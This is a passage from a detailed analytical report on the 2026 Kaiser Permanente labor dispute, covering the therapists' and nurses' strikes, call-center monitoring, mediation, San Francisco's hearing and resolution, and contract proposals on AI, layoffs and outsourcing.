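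- NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2026) records another charge over unilateral changes, which NUHW filed on March 24, 2026, six days after the strike. It was still open in May.
- A further record with the same title, NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2026), shows a charge of May 1 that alleges both unilateral changes and bad-faith bargaining. It was also open that month.

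The two charges from 2026 can't be the basis of the strike, because the union was already citing its triage charge in February. The 2024 entry doesn't identify the change the union objected to, so connecting it with triage would be a guess. These records therefore don't establish whether the triage charge is still pending, and they contain no finding that Kaiser broke the law, so the strikers' extra legal protection is also unconfirmed.

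### Kaiser's denial

In a March 16 message responding to the headlines, Kaiser Permanente told the therapists that "AI does not replace human assessment. It does not make care decisions," and that its care teams are "always at the center of decision-making with our patients." It said that AI could give clinicians more time for patients, and accused the union of distracting from the need to expand access to care. Kaiser had made the same denial in nearly the same words on March 4. After the strike, Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026) repeated that AI "does not make medical or care decisions" and does not replace "clinical judgment or human assessment."

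None of these three messages mentions telephone triage or the charge. The charge could succeed even if the denial is completely accurate, because a telephone representative with a script is human. Kaiser and the union were addressing different issues, and the union had encouraged this by putting AI at the top of its press releases.

Kaiser's denial is also about the present. A few weeks after the strike, Kaiser confirmed to NPR that it was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British company, "to assist members in accessing care," and said that Limbic was "not in use at this time." Limbic makes AI assistants for patient intake and other tasks, and a chatbot that teaches patients techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Kaiser may never buy any of them, and an intake assistant could just collect answers for a clinician to review. But Kaiser was considering AI for roughly the stage of care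 where its triage therapists had lost work, so their worry about what might come next was more than a "false narrative."

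## Why more than 23,000 nurses joined the strike

On paper, nurses made up about nine in ten of the Kaiser workers on strike on March 18. Their union, CNA, called a sympathy strike to support the therapists in their dispute with Kaiser. It covered the same 24 hours as the therapists' walkout, and CNA members picketed at the same five medical centers.

CNA belongs to National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, which published the announcement *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*. In it, CNA's president, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, explained the strike as solidarity, saying, "An injury to one of us is an injury to all of us." Dolores Trujillo, a Roseville nurse on CNA's board, said nurses would not stay silent while executives pushed "untested and potentially unsafe or ineffective A.I. on our patients." CNA did not list any contract demands of its own.

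### How many stayed off work

The figure of 23,000 came from CNA before the strike. The San Francisco Chronicle reported on March 16 that more than 23,000 members "will participate," according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. Afterward, Insurance Journal wrote that this many nurses had joined the therapists, and KTVU reported about 23,000 nurses on the picket lines. But the number is close to CNA's entire Kaiser membership in Northern California, and nobody seems to have counted the nurses who took part.

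The 23,000 nurses can't all have picketed, since that would have meant an average of 4,600 at each site, and the march in Oakland drew several hundred people. They can't all have missed a shift either, because hospital nurses work in rotation and many would have had that Wednesday off anyway. In the body of its press release, the therapists' union, NUHW, was more careful and promised "thousands of registered nurses."

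Kaiser presumably knows how many nurses did not come to work, but it has not published a number. It said that its facilities were open and that it had plans to keep its hospitals staffed. Both could be true if few nurses joined the strike, or if many did and Kaiser brought in enough temporary nurses.

Even less information is available about Local 39, the engineers' union, which also called a sympathy strike. People's World reported that engineers joined the picket lines but did not give a number.

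### Striking with a contract in force

CNA's members were in the last year of a four-year contract ratified in December 2022, according to National Nurses United's *21,000 Northern California Kaiser nurses ratify new four-year contract*. Most union contracts bar strikes until they expire. The nurses could still walk out because federal law protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection," and courts have long held that this includes honoring another union's picket line.

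A union can give up that right in a contract, but it has to do so clearly. The leading case in California also involved CNA. In 1998 the union told Children's Hospital in Oakland that its nurses would strike for a day in support of the x-ray technologists. The technologists' strike never happened, but the hospital had already canceled some surgeries and transferred patients, and it sued CNA for the cost. In *Children's Hospital Medical Center of Northern California v. California Nurses Association* (Reinhardt, 2002), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for the union.

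The hospital's contract banned strikes in general and did not mention sympathy strikes. The court held that an employer relying on such a clause must also show, from the bargaining history and the two sides' conduct, that both meant it to cover sympathy strikes. The history at Children's Hospital suggested that they did not. In 1987 the hospital had offered CNA a concession in return for an explicit ban on sympathy strikes, which it would have had little reason to do if the contract already banned them. The NLRB had started from the opposite presumption, that a general ban does cover sympathy strikes, but it let unions rebut this with the same kind of evidence. Reinhardt thought the difference had little practical effect.

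CNA's contract with Kaiser had a similar clause in 2011, which said there would be "no strikes, lockouts, or other stoppages or interruptions of work," according to Courthouse News' *Kaiser Can Sue Nurses Over Sympathy Strike*. If the 2022 contract kept that wording, the nurses were probably within their rights to strike in March 2026. But Kaiser's history with CNA is less favorable to the union than the hospital's was, because Kaiser has gone to court over whether the clause bars sympathy strikes.

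In September 2011, three weeks after their own contract began, CNA's nurses struck for 24 hours in support of NUHW. Kaiser filed a grievance and then sued to force the union into arbitration (California Healthline, *Kaiser Sues Calif. Nurses Union, Claiming Recent Strike Violated Contract*). CNA replied that the contract's strike ban did not apply to sympathy strikes and that only the union could file grievances. A judge refused to dismiss the suit, and the two sides later agreed to arbitrate, Courthouse News reported. Neither seems to have announced the result. Kaiser brought a similar claim against a local of the Office and Professional Employees International Union over another one-day sympathy strike, and a judge sent that to arbitration too (Brill, 2023, *Union Must Face Kaiser's Sympathy Strike Claim In Arbitration*).

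In 2011, Kaiser alleged that CNA's description of the nurses' walkout as a sympathy strike was "a ruse." The appeals court defined sympathy strikers as having no primary objective of their own. Kaiser might have made the same argument in 2026, because CNA called AI a key concern for nurses too and its own contract talks were due to begin that summer. The argument would have been hard to prove, since two groups of workers can share a worry without making the same demand, and Kaiser doesn't appear to have tried it.

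A nurse who joined the strike took little risk. Before an earlier sympathy strike, CNA told members that Kaiser could not discipline or fire them for taking part. Welsh's *Sympathy strikes at Kaiser Hospital* quotes a fact sheet in which another Kaiser union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, argued that workers who support an unfair labor practice strike share the strikers' protection against permanent replacement. By that argument, the nurses' protection depended partly on the therapists' unfair labor practice charge, but this hardly mattered for a one-day strike.

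### An alliance older than the AI dispute

CNA supported NUHW well before either union was campaigning against AI. After the 2011 strike, therapists struck for five days in December 2018, and CNA and Local 39 both gave notice of sympathy strikes for all five days. Kaiser wrote in *Notices received for NUHW strike, CNA and Local 39 sympathy strikes* that it was "disappointed" because it had agreed to "generous contracts with them both" earlier that year. NUHW's *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers* said the notices told Kaiser that these workers had a right to strike. That suggests the decision was left largely to individual nurses and engineers, and the notices do not show that many of them walked out.

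The nurses have also supported the engineers. In November 2021, when Local 39 had been on strike at Kaiser for about two months, CNA called a 24-hour sympathy strike at 21 facilities. Cathy Kennedy, then CNA's president, explained the decision with the same "injury to one" sentence that Gutierrez Vo used in 2026, National Nurses United reported.

*CNA Sympathy Strike with Local 39* (Napa Solano Central Labor Council, 2021) gives CNA's instructions for that day, which show how a sympathy strike works in a hospital. Nurses did not have to call in, because the union had already notified Kaiser that they might be absent. Nurses on duty when the strike began were to hand over their patients to a replacement or, if there was none, to a manager. A task force of nurses on the picket line would decide whether to send someone back inside for an emergency.

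In 2021, two Kaiser nursing executives, Williamson and Hill, wrote in *A message to our nurses* that they respected the right to join "a protected strike" but hoped nurses would come to work. They also complained that Local 39 wanted bigger raises than other unions had accepted. Kaiser did not publicly threaten the nurses that year. In its public response in 2026, Kaiser mostly discussed AI, and it accused the unions of misrepresenting its plans.

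CNA does not seem to have called a sympathy strike during the therapists' ten-week strike in 2022. It was busy with its own contract talks, which had begun that June, and the nurses were preparing for a two-day strike in November when they reached a deal, according to National Nurses United's *Largest private-sector nurses strike averted*. That makes AI a poor explanation for CNA's general support of NUHW, but AI may help explain why CNA joined this strike, since nurses had been protesting Kaiser's technology for two years.

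### What nurses say about Kaiser's technology

In April 2024 nurses rallied outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital with signs reading "Trust Nurses Not AI." Among other things, they were protesting software meant to flag hospital patients who are about to get worse. Kaiser credits the program with saving about 500 lives a year. Gutierrez Vo told KQED that it raised false alarms and missed some patients who were deteriorating quickly. The program could save many lives and still make these mistakes.

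CNA picketed 22 Kaiser facilities in September 2025, this time over layoffs as well as AI. Eric Newsom, an intensive care nurse, wanted any AI in his job to give nurses more time with their patients, according to *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025).

Some of the technology that nurses dislike may not be AI. Amy Scott-Slovick, who has worked at Kaiser in Walnut Creek for 29 years, told The Almanac about cameras that replace the employees who sit with patients who are confused or likely to fall. If a patient tries to get out of bed, a remote monitor alerts the staff, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond, whether software or a person is watching the screen. CNA says it stopped a similar pilot program, but Scott-Slovick said the cameras were in use in September 2026, so the pilot may have been at another hospital.

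### The call centers

The most detailed complaints come from the roughly 1,000 CNA nurses who answer Kaiser's advice and triage lines. Unlike the telephone representatives in the therapists' dispute, they are licensed, and they say Kaiser's monitoring keeps them from using their judgment. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup for its July 2026 report that calls longer than 15 minutes routinely lead to criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time counts toward a monthly score. They also described software meant to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive or answering too slowly.

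Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse in Vallejo, had to keep a suicidal man on the line for more than an hour until the police arrived. She knew the call would spoil her average call time for weeks. Another nurse said she had held back from comforting a woman who had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer because she feared a reprimand. Nurses used to have about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves, but they now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy.

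AI became an issue mainly through a test. Nurses said that in the summer of 2024, Kaiser began trying out a tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' and patients' voices. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time." Nurses organized a petition, and the test ended that November, but managers told union representatives that the tool might return. Pa Vue, another call-center nurse, said colleagues also got lower scores for going against software recommendations. If so, this matters more for patients than the tone tool did, because it would give nurses a reason to follow the software when they think it is wrong.

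Kaiser denied the central claim. A spokesperson said the company "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" and that people review the results of any tools it uses in call centers. Kaiser would not answer questions about the tone tool, including whether patients knew about it. Its denial is hard to reconcile with Vue's account of losing points for repeating advice to a patient with possible heart trouble, unless managers penalize long calls under another heading, such as efficiency. A few monthly score sheets would probably show whether long calls lower agents' scores.

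Seven people are less than 1 percent of the call-center nurses, and some of the seven had left. All three whom the article names have represented the union in meetings with managers, so they know of many cases besides their own, but mostly those of nurses in trouble. Their accounts agree closely enough that it is likely some managers press nurses about long calls. They can't show how common this is, and Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired for it.

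The interviews are even weaker evidence of harm to patients, because nurses rarely learn what happens to callers after they hang up. CalMatters asked the state regulator in 2024 for patients' complaints about call times at Kaiser, and there were none. That is only mildly reassuring, since a patient whose nurse cut a call short would have no way of knowing about a target. The Markup also cites a 2023 survey of call centers in four countries, in which workers under AI monitoring had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. This supports what the nurses say about stress, but the survey was not about Kaiser or medical errors.

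Pressure to keep calls short is also much older than the current software. Kaiser faced criticism in 2002 for paying bonuses to call-center workers who kept their calls brief, though these workers were not nurses. AI could make this kind of supervision cheaper and more constant, and a union could reasonably worry about that before negotiating a contract.

### The nurses' own contract

Those negotiations began in July 2026, four months after the sympathy strike. CNA would not say at the time what it would ask for on AI. By September it wanted registered nurses to help decide how Kaiser tests and introduces the technology. It also wanted safe staffing on every unit and shift.

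On September 1, nurses held informational pickets, which are demonstrations without a work stoppage, at Kaiser sites across California (KALW, *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI*, 2026). CNA had planned them for 22 facilities. Kaiser responded that it meets or exceeds the state's required nurse-to-patient ratios, that a typical staff nurse in Northern California earns over $100 an hour, and that 95 percent of CNA's nurses there stay from one year to the next. The high retention suggests that most nurses find the job worth keeping, but because pay is about 7 percent above the market, it is weaker evidence that they think staffing is safe.

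In *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026), Kaiser Permanente said that technology does not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment "or replace them in the delivery of patient care," and that its contract with CNA already contains these principles. So Kaiser says it has accepted for its nurses something close to the assurance it refused to give the Northern California therapists. This weakens any argument that such language is unworkable for a company that needs flexibility.

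CNA's existing contract requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but the union says nurses sometimes get no notice, and it has resorted to asking members to report any AI they come across. A general principle doesn't help much if the union doesn't know which systems its members work with. A say in testing would at least involve nurses before a tool is introduced.

In the latest public news between the two sides, an arbitrator found that Kaiser owes wages to more than 1,000 nurses after a payroll error, according to KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* of October 5. The union puts the total in the tens of millions of dollars. Kaiser disputed CNA's description of the case as "wage theft" but said it would comply. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced an agreement on the new contract or a strike. At the same point in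 2022, the nurses had just ratified their contract.

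## Mediation and public hearings after the strike

Neither the strike nor four days of mediation in August produced a contract. As of early December 2026, Kaiser and NUHW do not appear to have announced an agreement or another strike. The therapists have apparently been working without a new contract for 14 months.

The two sides met a week after the strike, on March 25, and again on March 31. Kaiser Permanente said NUHW had presented counterproposals on technology and wages, but complained in the same message that the union had not answered Kaiser's "comprehensive proposal." Kaiser listed three changes it considered essential, concerning its use of outside therapists, the ratio of new to returning patients, and the definition of indirect patient care time. AI was not on the list, so an agreement on AI alone would not have settled the contract. Kaiser also refused to accept "restrictive contract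 language" on technology.

Kaiser and NUHW planned to meet again on April 24 and April 30, and apparently did, judging by Kaiser's count of sessions. On May 1, NUHW filed its bad-faith bargaining charge with the NLRB. About a month passed without talks. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the therapists that at the 34th session, on June 4, the union offered no new proposals and rejected a joint committee on AI. Kaiser said the talks were "at a standstill," and both sides agreed to try mediation.

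### The quarrel over dates

Mediation took more than two months to begin. In a July 1 message, *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser Permanente executives accused leaders of the union, NUHW, of "stalling." They wrote that Kaiser was ready to start as soon as possible, but that NUHW had refused to agree to any dates and was not available until August.

NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026) blames the deadlock on Kaiser's "insistence on three contract demands" but does not explain the wait before mediation. During the wait, the union filed its complaint about the online questionnaire on July 20 and testified at a public hearing in San Francisco the next day. It may have wanted to do both before meeting with a mediator, or its bargaining team, who are working therapists, may have been hard to schedule in summer.

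Delay cost the therapists money because Kaiser refused to backdate their raises. Kaiser estimated in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have earned up to $5,900 more since October 2025 under its earlier offers. If all 2,400 therapists lost that much, Kaiser saved about $14 million. Kaiser presented the lost pay as a reason for the therapists to press their union to settle quickly, but the savings gave Kaiser less reason to settle quickly itself.

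### What a mediator can and cannot do

A mediator is a neutral person who helps two sides reach an agreement. Mediators often meet each side separately, carry offers between them, and suggest compromises that neither wants to be the first to propose. They can't impose a contract or decide who is right. An arbitrator can set the terms, but normally only if both sides have agreed beforehand to accept the decision.

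Mediation does not rule out a strike. In September 2025, Kaiser and a different group of unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, jointly approved Darrell Steinberg and Mark Ghaly as mediators (Kaiser Permanente, *Work continues to reach new national agreement*, 2025). Within a week, several of those unions had given strike notice (Kaiser Permanente, *Despite strong offer on the table, strike notices received*, 2025).

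Steinberg had helped settle both of the therapists' long strikes, in Northern California in 2022 and in Southern California in 2025. LAist reported that Governor Newsom urged the two sides to use mediation in February 2025, about four months into the southern strike. In both cases Kaiser had been without many of its therapists for weeks or months. In August 2026 they were all at work, so Kaiser probably felt less pressure to compromise.

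Mediation took place from August 11 to 14. In a September 1 press release, *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026), NUHW reported no progress toward an agreement and no further mediation dates. The union also said that members had authorized a three-day strike, but did not say when they had voted, by what margin, or when the strike might happen. Neither side seems to have named the mediator or described what was discussed. On September 2, KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reported that the two sides had not scheduled their next negotiation.

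Kaiser had offered a 5 percent raise on ratification and another 4.5 percent in October 2026 if the therapists had ratified the contract by then. October passed with no sign of a vote. Kaiser doesn't appear to have said whether therapists could still get the second raise.

A long deadlock also carries a legal risk for the union, because Kaiser could impose its last offer if bargaining reached a genuine impasse. Kaiser has spoken of a "standstill" and a "stalemate," but it doesn't appear to have declared an impasse. It has reason to be careful about declaring one, because an employer usually can't rely on an impasse that its own unlawful conduct helped to cause, and NUHW has accused Kaiser of such conduct.

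### The contract that was ratified

On March 20, two days after the therapists' strike, another union, UNAC/UHCP, announced that its members had ratified a contract with Kaiser that runs until September 2029. UNAC/UHCP has roughly 31,000 members, including nurses, physician assistants and midwives. Piedmont Exedra's *After multiple strikes, Kaiser workers ratify new contract, ending labor dispute* (2026) ran a photo of the therapists' strike with a caption that wrongly described it as part of a dispute that "ended with a newly ratified contract," which may lead some readers to think the therapists' dispute ended in March. Pleasanton Weekly's *Kaiser Permanente health care workers ratify new contract* (2026) used the same story and also showed the therapists, but its caption did not make this mistake.

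### The San Francisco hearing

While the contract talks were stalled, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 on June 30 to hold a hearing on Kaiser's contract proposals. Supervisor Chyanne Chen called the hearing after Kaiser employees and other constituents complained to her. The board's *Motion No. M26-56* (2026) calls for examining how the proposals could affect residents, city employees insured by Kaiser, Kaiser's therapists and professional standards. It asks NUHW and the chief executives of Kaiser's health plan and its Northern California medical group to report to the board.

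San Francisco is also a large Kaiser customer. The city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees, KQED reported. (*San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives 69,000 city employees, a figure that may include their families.) If therapy gets harder to obtain, the city will be paying for coverage that its workers can't fully use.

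Three therapists addressed the board on July 21. Ilana Marcucci-Morris said she had seen AI make errors in patient care at work, though KQED's account doesn't include an example. Tianna Lui, who works for Kaiser in San Francisco, said LGBTQ+ patients had "waited forever" to find a therapist with a similar background. Lui thought it unethical to give such patients a single take-it-or-leave-it option. That is a reasonable objection to automated referral, but a hurried human scheduler could also offer only one option.

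Speaking about outsourcing, Molly Parsons called Kaiser's integrated system "an excellent model" and could not understand why the company would separate mental health care from it. Kaiser advertises that a member's doctor, pharmacist and therapist work together, which is harder when the therapist works for another company. But Kaiser already sends many patients to outside therapists, and the state found in 2023 that those therapists offered quicker follow-up appointments than Kaiser's own staff.

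The board also heard from two outside experts, whom NUHW had announced in *Tuesday SF supervisors to hold Kaiser mental health hearing* (2026). According to NUHW, Jasmine Smith, of the California chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, accepted that AI could help with administrative tasks and assist clinicians, but did not want it to influence how quickly someone gets care because it might reinforce existing disparities. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, predicted that replacing therapists would save Kaiser money at first but cost it more later. The union's account of her testimony gives no figures, and the prediction would be hard to test before Kaiser replaces any therapists.

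### Kaiser's empty chair

Kaiser declined to attend. According to Becker's, it sent the board a letter dated July 16 denying that it used AI to decide on patients' care, replace its licensed staff or "provide therapy instead of therapists." The last denial is more specific than those Kaiser made in March. But like them, the parts of the letter Becker's quoted covered only Kaiser's current use of AI, and the supervisors were asking about a contract that would last for years.

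Several supervisors took offense. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, said Kaiser's absence suggested to him that the workers' picture was "pretty accurate." This inference is weak, because Kaiser was three weeks from mediation and might not have wanted its executives to discuss contract terms in public, whether or not the union's claims were true. It also had little reason to expect a neutral audience. In a union statement quoted in *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use* (Maxwell, 2026), Chen said that Kaiser should work with its clinicians and "not try to silence them."

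When the board considered an earlier resolution on Kaiser's mental health care in 2019, company representatives lobbied against it and spoke at the meeting but won no votes, according to NUHW's *SF Supervisors approve mental health resolution as political pressure builds against Kaiser*. Kaiser's absence in 2026 probably lost it no votes, but it meant that nobody could ask its executives how the online questionnaire works, or why they had accepted a sentence about AI in Southern California and refused it in Northern California.

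### A resolution that does not bind Kaiser

The supervisors unanimously adopted Chen's resolution on September 1, calling on Kaiser to withdraw three contract demands and negotiate an agreement that preserves its therapists' clinical authority. The demands concern control over AI, layoffs linked to outsourcing, and Kaiser's "sole discretion" over how it organizes mental health care. Local News Matters summarized the resolution on September 3 as a call to limit AI in mental health services, but only one of the three demands is mainly about AI.

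The wording closely follows the union's, including its nickname for the demands, the "Terrible Three." The supervisors' unanimous vote is therefore good evidence of NUHW's political support in San Francisco, but it adds little to the evidence about Kaiser's plans.

The resolution does not legally bind Kaiser. It states the board's opinion, and federal law leaves the terms of a private company's union contract to the company and the union. Cities can't easily use their other powers to get around this. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not make a taxi company settle a strike as a condition of renewing its franchise.

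San Francisco has more freedom as a customer. When it next negotiates coverage, it could ask Kaiser for guarantees on access to therapy, or it could offer its employees more alternatives to Kaiser. Courts may object, however, if a city uses its purchasing to punish a company for its labor practices. News reports of the resolution don't mention either step. Even losing the whole account would cost Kaiser only a little over half a percent of the health plan's revenue, based on the 2022 total.

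The 2019 resolution is a useful precedent. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors supported a limit of ten business days on the wait for a return appointment, no more than one new patient for every five return visits, and an eventual end to outsourcing. The therapists did not get a contract until the following spring. The ten-day limit became state law in 2022, and Kaiser's Northern California contract includes a fixed ratio of new to returning patients, which Kaiser now wants to remove. The resolution may not have caused either change, since NUHW was also pursuing its demands by other means.

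Responding to the 2026 resolution, Kaiser told Becker's that it disagreed with the union's "characterization of our behavioral health processes" and wanted a fair agreement. Becker's also wrote that Kaiser "said it is currently using AI to record therapy sessions and screen patients." This apparent admission is probably a reporting mistake, as the sentence resembles one in NUHW's press release, which accused Kaiser of using AI to record sessions and "algorithms" to screen patients. Becker's article also included Kaiser's usual denial about the questionnaire.

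Lui made a better argument to KALW that applies whether or not the questionnaire counts as AI. Lui said that "AI or these surveys or these questionnaires" can't really tell whether someone is in mania. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 has questions about mania, so a patient with bipolar disorder could answer every question honestly and still look like someone with ordinary depression.

### The Democratic Party and state law

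In August the California Democratic Party passed its own resolution, which NUHW published in full. The party said that AI in mental health care must "support and augment, rather than replace the clinical judgment of licensed clinicians." It also called for informed consent, human oversight of clinical decisions and transparency about algorithms.

NUHW presented the party's resolution as one of several statements against Kaiser's use of AI, but the resolution was more cautious. It named Kaiser only in the preamble, as an example of a large provider using AI for screening, triage, documentation and care recommendations, and did not mention the contract or ask Kaiser to do anything. Kaiser already says that AI does not replace clinical judgment, so it could endorse most of the resolution without changing its position. Transparency would be harder for Kaiser to endorse, because it won't explain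 how its questionnaire works.

The party's resolution isn't binding either, but Democrats control both houses of the state legislature. Romeo reported in August that workers and policymakers were seeking safeguards on AI in health care through legislation as well as union contracts. NUHW's complaint to the DMHC could do more than either resolution to change how Kaiser treats patients, because California already limits health plans' use of algorithms and the department can enforce those limits.

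## What the contract proposals say about AI and layoffs

The San Francisco supervisors judged Kaiser's intentions largely by its contract proposals. Proposals are useful evidence because a company that plans to replace workers has a reason to oppose contract terms that would forbid it. But companies also seek flexibility that they never use, and much of what the public knows about these proposals comes from summaries by one side or the other.

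### The Southern California clause

NUHW wants a sentence from the 2025 Southern California contract that it usually quotes as saying new technology "is not to replace but to assist" therapists. The actual wording is slightly softer. In NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), both sides acknowledge that new technology, including AI, "is not intended to replace, but to assist" therapists.

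That is a statement of purpose, and it doesn't forbid anything. The negotiators did write a ban elsewhere in the contract, where Kaiser agrees not to use volunteers or summer youth workers to displace therapists, cut their hours or fill jobs they used to hold. Read literally, the contract gives therapists stronger protection against being replaced by those workers than by software.

The rest of the article has more force because it requires Kaiser to notify the union before introducing technology that materially affects therapists' working conditions. If the union asks, Kaiser must also involve a committee on professional practice to ensure that the new tool fits the article's principles. Two of those principles are that technology should support clinical decisions and that it will not put any therapist's license at risk.

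If therapists thought Kaiser had broken the clause, NUHW could file a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract. If three rounds of talks with managers failed to resolve it, the dispute would go to binding arbitration. The arbitrator can't add to the contract's terms. The therapists also couldn't strike over the issue, because they have agreed not to strike before the contract ends in September 2028.

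If Kaiser introduced a triage chatbot in Los Angeles and then cut a team of therapists, NUHW would argue under the clause that the chatbot had replaced them. Kaiser would probably answer that it had wanted patients to be seen faster. The union would then need evidence, such as an internal budget, that the aim was to spend less on therapists, and it could easily lose.

### Why refuse a weak promise?

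According to NUHW, when Kaiser refused the same language in the north, therapists asked whether the refusal meant layoffs were coming, and Kaiser's negotiators answered that they needed flexibility. The union's account is believable because Kaiser constantly uses the word "flexibility" in its own messages about scheduling and outside therapists.

Kaiser's refusal looks suspicious because the promise would have put little burden on the company, but Kaiser may have seen it as a concession it didn't want to repeat after accepting it in the south at the end of a six-month strike.

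Kaiser may also dislike NUHW's sentence because an arbitrator would have to decide what it meant. Some evidence for this comes from talks about AI in 2025 between Kaiser and a group of other unions, which Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched and describe in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Managers in those talks mentioned the need to move quickly more often than any other interest. One of them warned that a promise to involve workers at the "inception" of new technology could lead to grievances, because it is hard to define when a project begins.

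The expired northern contract has no article on technology. In September 2025 Kaiser offered to tell therapists about, and discuss, new technology that would "materially impact" them or the way they practice, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025). The offer was close to the notice requirement in the southern contract and included no promise about what the technology would be used for.

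### Layoffs and outside therapists

Kaiser could already lay off therapists under the expired contract, NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*, which lists layoffs among the rights of management. Kaiser has to give the union 60 days' notice, negotiate over the effects on staff and normally lay off the newest employees first. For a year afterward, it must offer suitable vacancies to the people it laid off. The article on layoffs doesn't mention technology, so it presumably allowed layoffs because of AI too.

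The old contract does have one important limit on layoffs. In a fact sheet for the San Francisco hearing, NUHW (2026) quoted language saying that Kaiser's use of outside therapists to meet appointment deadlines "will NOT result in the elimination" of its own therapists. Kaiser wants to replace this with language saying that the use of outside providers may "result in the elimination" of therapists' jobs, with severance for those who lose them. The union reads this as permission to outsource more care.

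Kaiser cites access to care as its reason for wanting freer use of its external network. In October 2025, it told the therapists that outside providers were seeing about half of its patients and that it relied on them because of a nationwide shortage of clinicians. By March 2026, it said it wanted to use the network "without constraint."

This explains why Kaiser wants to send patients to outside providers, but not why it needs to be able to eliminate jobs when it does. If therapists are as scarce as Kaiser claims, it should want to keep all the ones it has. Kaiser could perhaps answer that shortages vary by place and specialty, so it might have too many therapists in one clinic and too few in another. But the old contract already lets it lay people off for reasons other than outsourcing.

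NUHW treats the severance terms as a sign that Kaiser is preparing for layoffs. The terms do show that Kaiser's negotiators have thought about layoffs, but severance would also help workers who were laid off. The old contract guarantees laid-off workers only two weeks' notice or two weeks' pay, while Southern California therapists who lose their jobs to outsourcing get three months' pay and benefits if they agree not to sue.

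### Control of the model of care

Kaiser also wants "sole discretion" over how it organizes mental health care, including the power to change its "operating and clinical models of care." NUHW wrote that Kaiser was demanding this "for the first time." That may be true of Northern California, but the same words are in the contract NUHW signed for Southern California. Article 11 of that contract, which also contains the severance terms, gives Kaiser sole discretion over the model of care and the external network. It lets Kaiser refer patients to outside providers when its own appointments would come too late, or whenever it judges that this would improve access or meet patients' expectations.

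The union has therefore already accepted for its southern members much of what it calls "terrible" in the north. NUHW wants the southern contract's AI clause without Article 11, while Kaiser wants the main terms of Article 11 without the AI clause. Northern therapists are entitled to hold out for a better contract than their colleagues got. But if Kaiser's refusal of the AI clause is evidence of a plan to replace therapists, its request for Article 11 is weaker evidence, because Kaiser asked for the same powers in the south while agreeing that technology was meant to assist.

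The northern therapists currently have some say in how Kaiser organizes care. In 2022 the two sides agreed that therapists and managers would work "collaboratively" to find better practices and adopt them across the region, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW bargaining update, Aug. 12, 2022* (2022). Kaiser's general argument for loosening the contract is that it needs flexibility to improve access.

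NUHW goes too far in arguing that sole discretion over the model of care would force therapists to surrender the clinical authority that state law and professional standards require. A model of care is the overall design of a service, such as who handles intake and when patients go into groups, and no union contract can release Kaiser from state law on who makes clinical decisions.

The clause could still matter a lot for AI. A union can sign away its right to bargain over a subject, and this wording would help Kaiser argue that NUHW had done so for triage. If the clause had been in the northern contract in January 2024, the union's charge over telephone triage would probably be much weaker. The next change to triage might involve a chatbot, so who controls the model of care may affect therapists' jobs more than the sentence about AI would.

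### Therapists' time

Kaiser's two remaining demands are about the working week. The old contract already lets Kaiser decide therapists' hours. It must discuss lasting changes to a clinic's normal schedule with the union, but the chief of service makes the final decision. The fixed ratio of new to returning patients, which Kaiser wants to abolish, does limit how it can fill those hours.

Kaiser Permanente argued that without the ratio, each therapist and manager could work out a schedule that suited the therapist's caseload. It later called such rules "outdated restrictions" that kept new patients from available clinicians. The union says the rules shorten the wait for return appointments. Both claims are probably right. A therapist who takes two more new patients a week helps two more people start treatment, but has two fewer openings for follow-ups and two more people who need them.

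Kaiser also wants to redefine indirect patient care time. In August 2026, it promised to maintain time for this work under a definition "that reflects how you actually work," but did not give the definition in its message. NUHW expects therapists to have less time to answer patients and prepare for appointments.

Full-time therapists under the southern contract get seven hours a week, about the same as in the north, but those hours cover training and administrative work as well as notes, and managers can book appointments into two of them. A therapist who spent one of the seven hours in training and two seeing patients would have four left for notes and administrative work.

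Neither proposal is about AI, but AI could become relevant here. If note-taking software makes notes quicker to write, Kaiser could argue that therapists need less time between appointments. Kaiser doesn't appear to have made that argument publicly.

### The AI committee

In June 2026 Kaiser proposed a joint AI committee of Kaiser leaders, mental health clinicians and union representatives. Kaiser said the committee would "provide input and recommendations" on the use of AI in mental health care. That description includes no power to block a tool. NUHW rejected the proposal, calling the committee "powerless" and saying that Kaiser could veto the union's appointees and ignore the committee's advice. Kaiser complained that the union had not engaged with the substance, and was still offering the committee in August.

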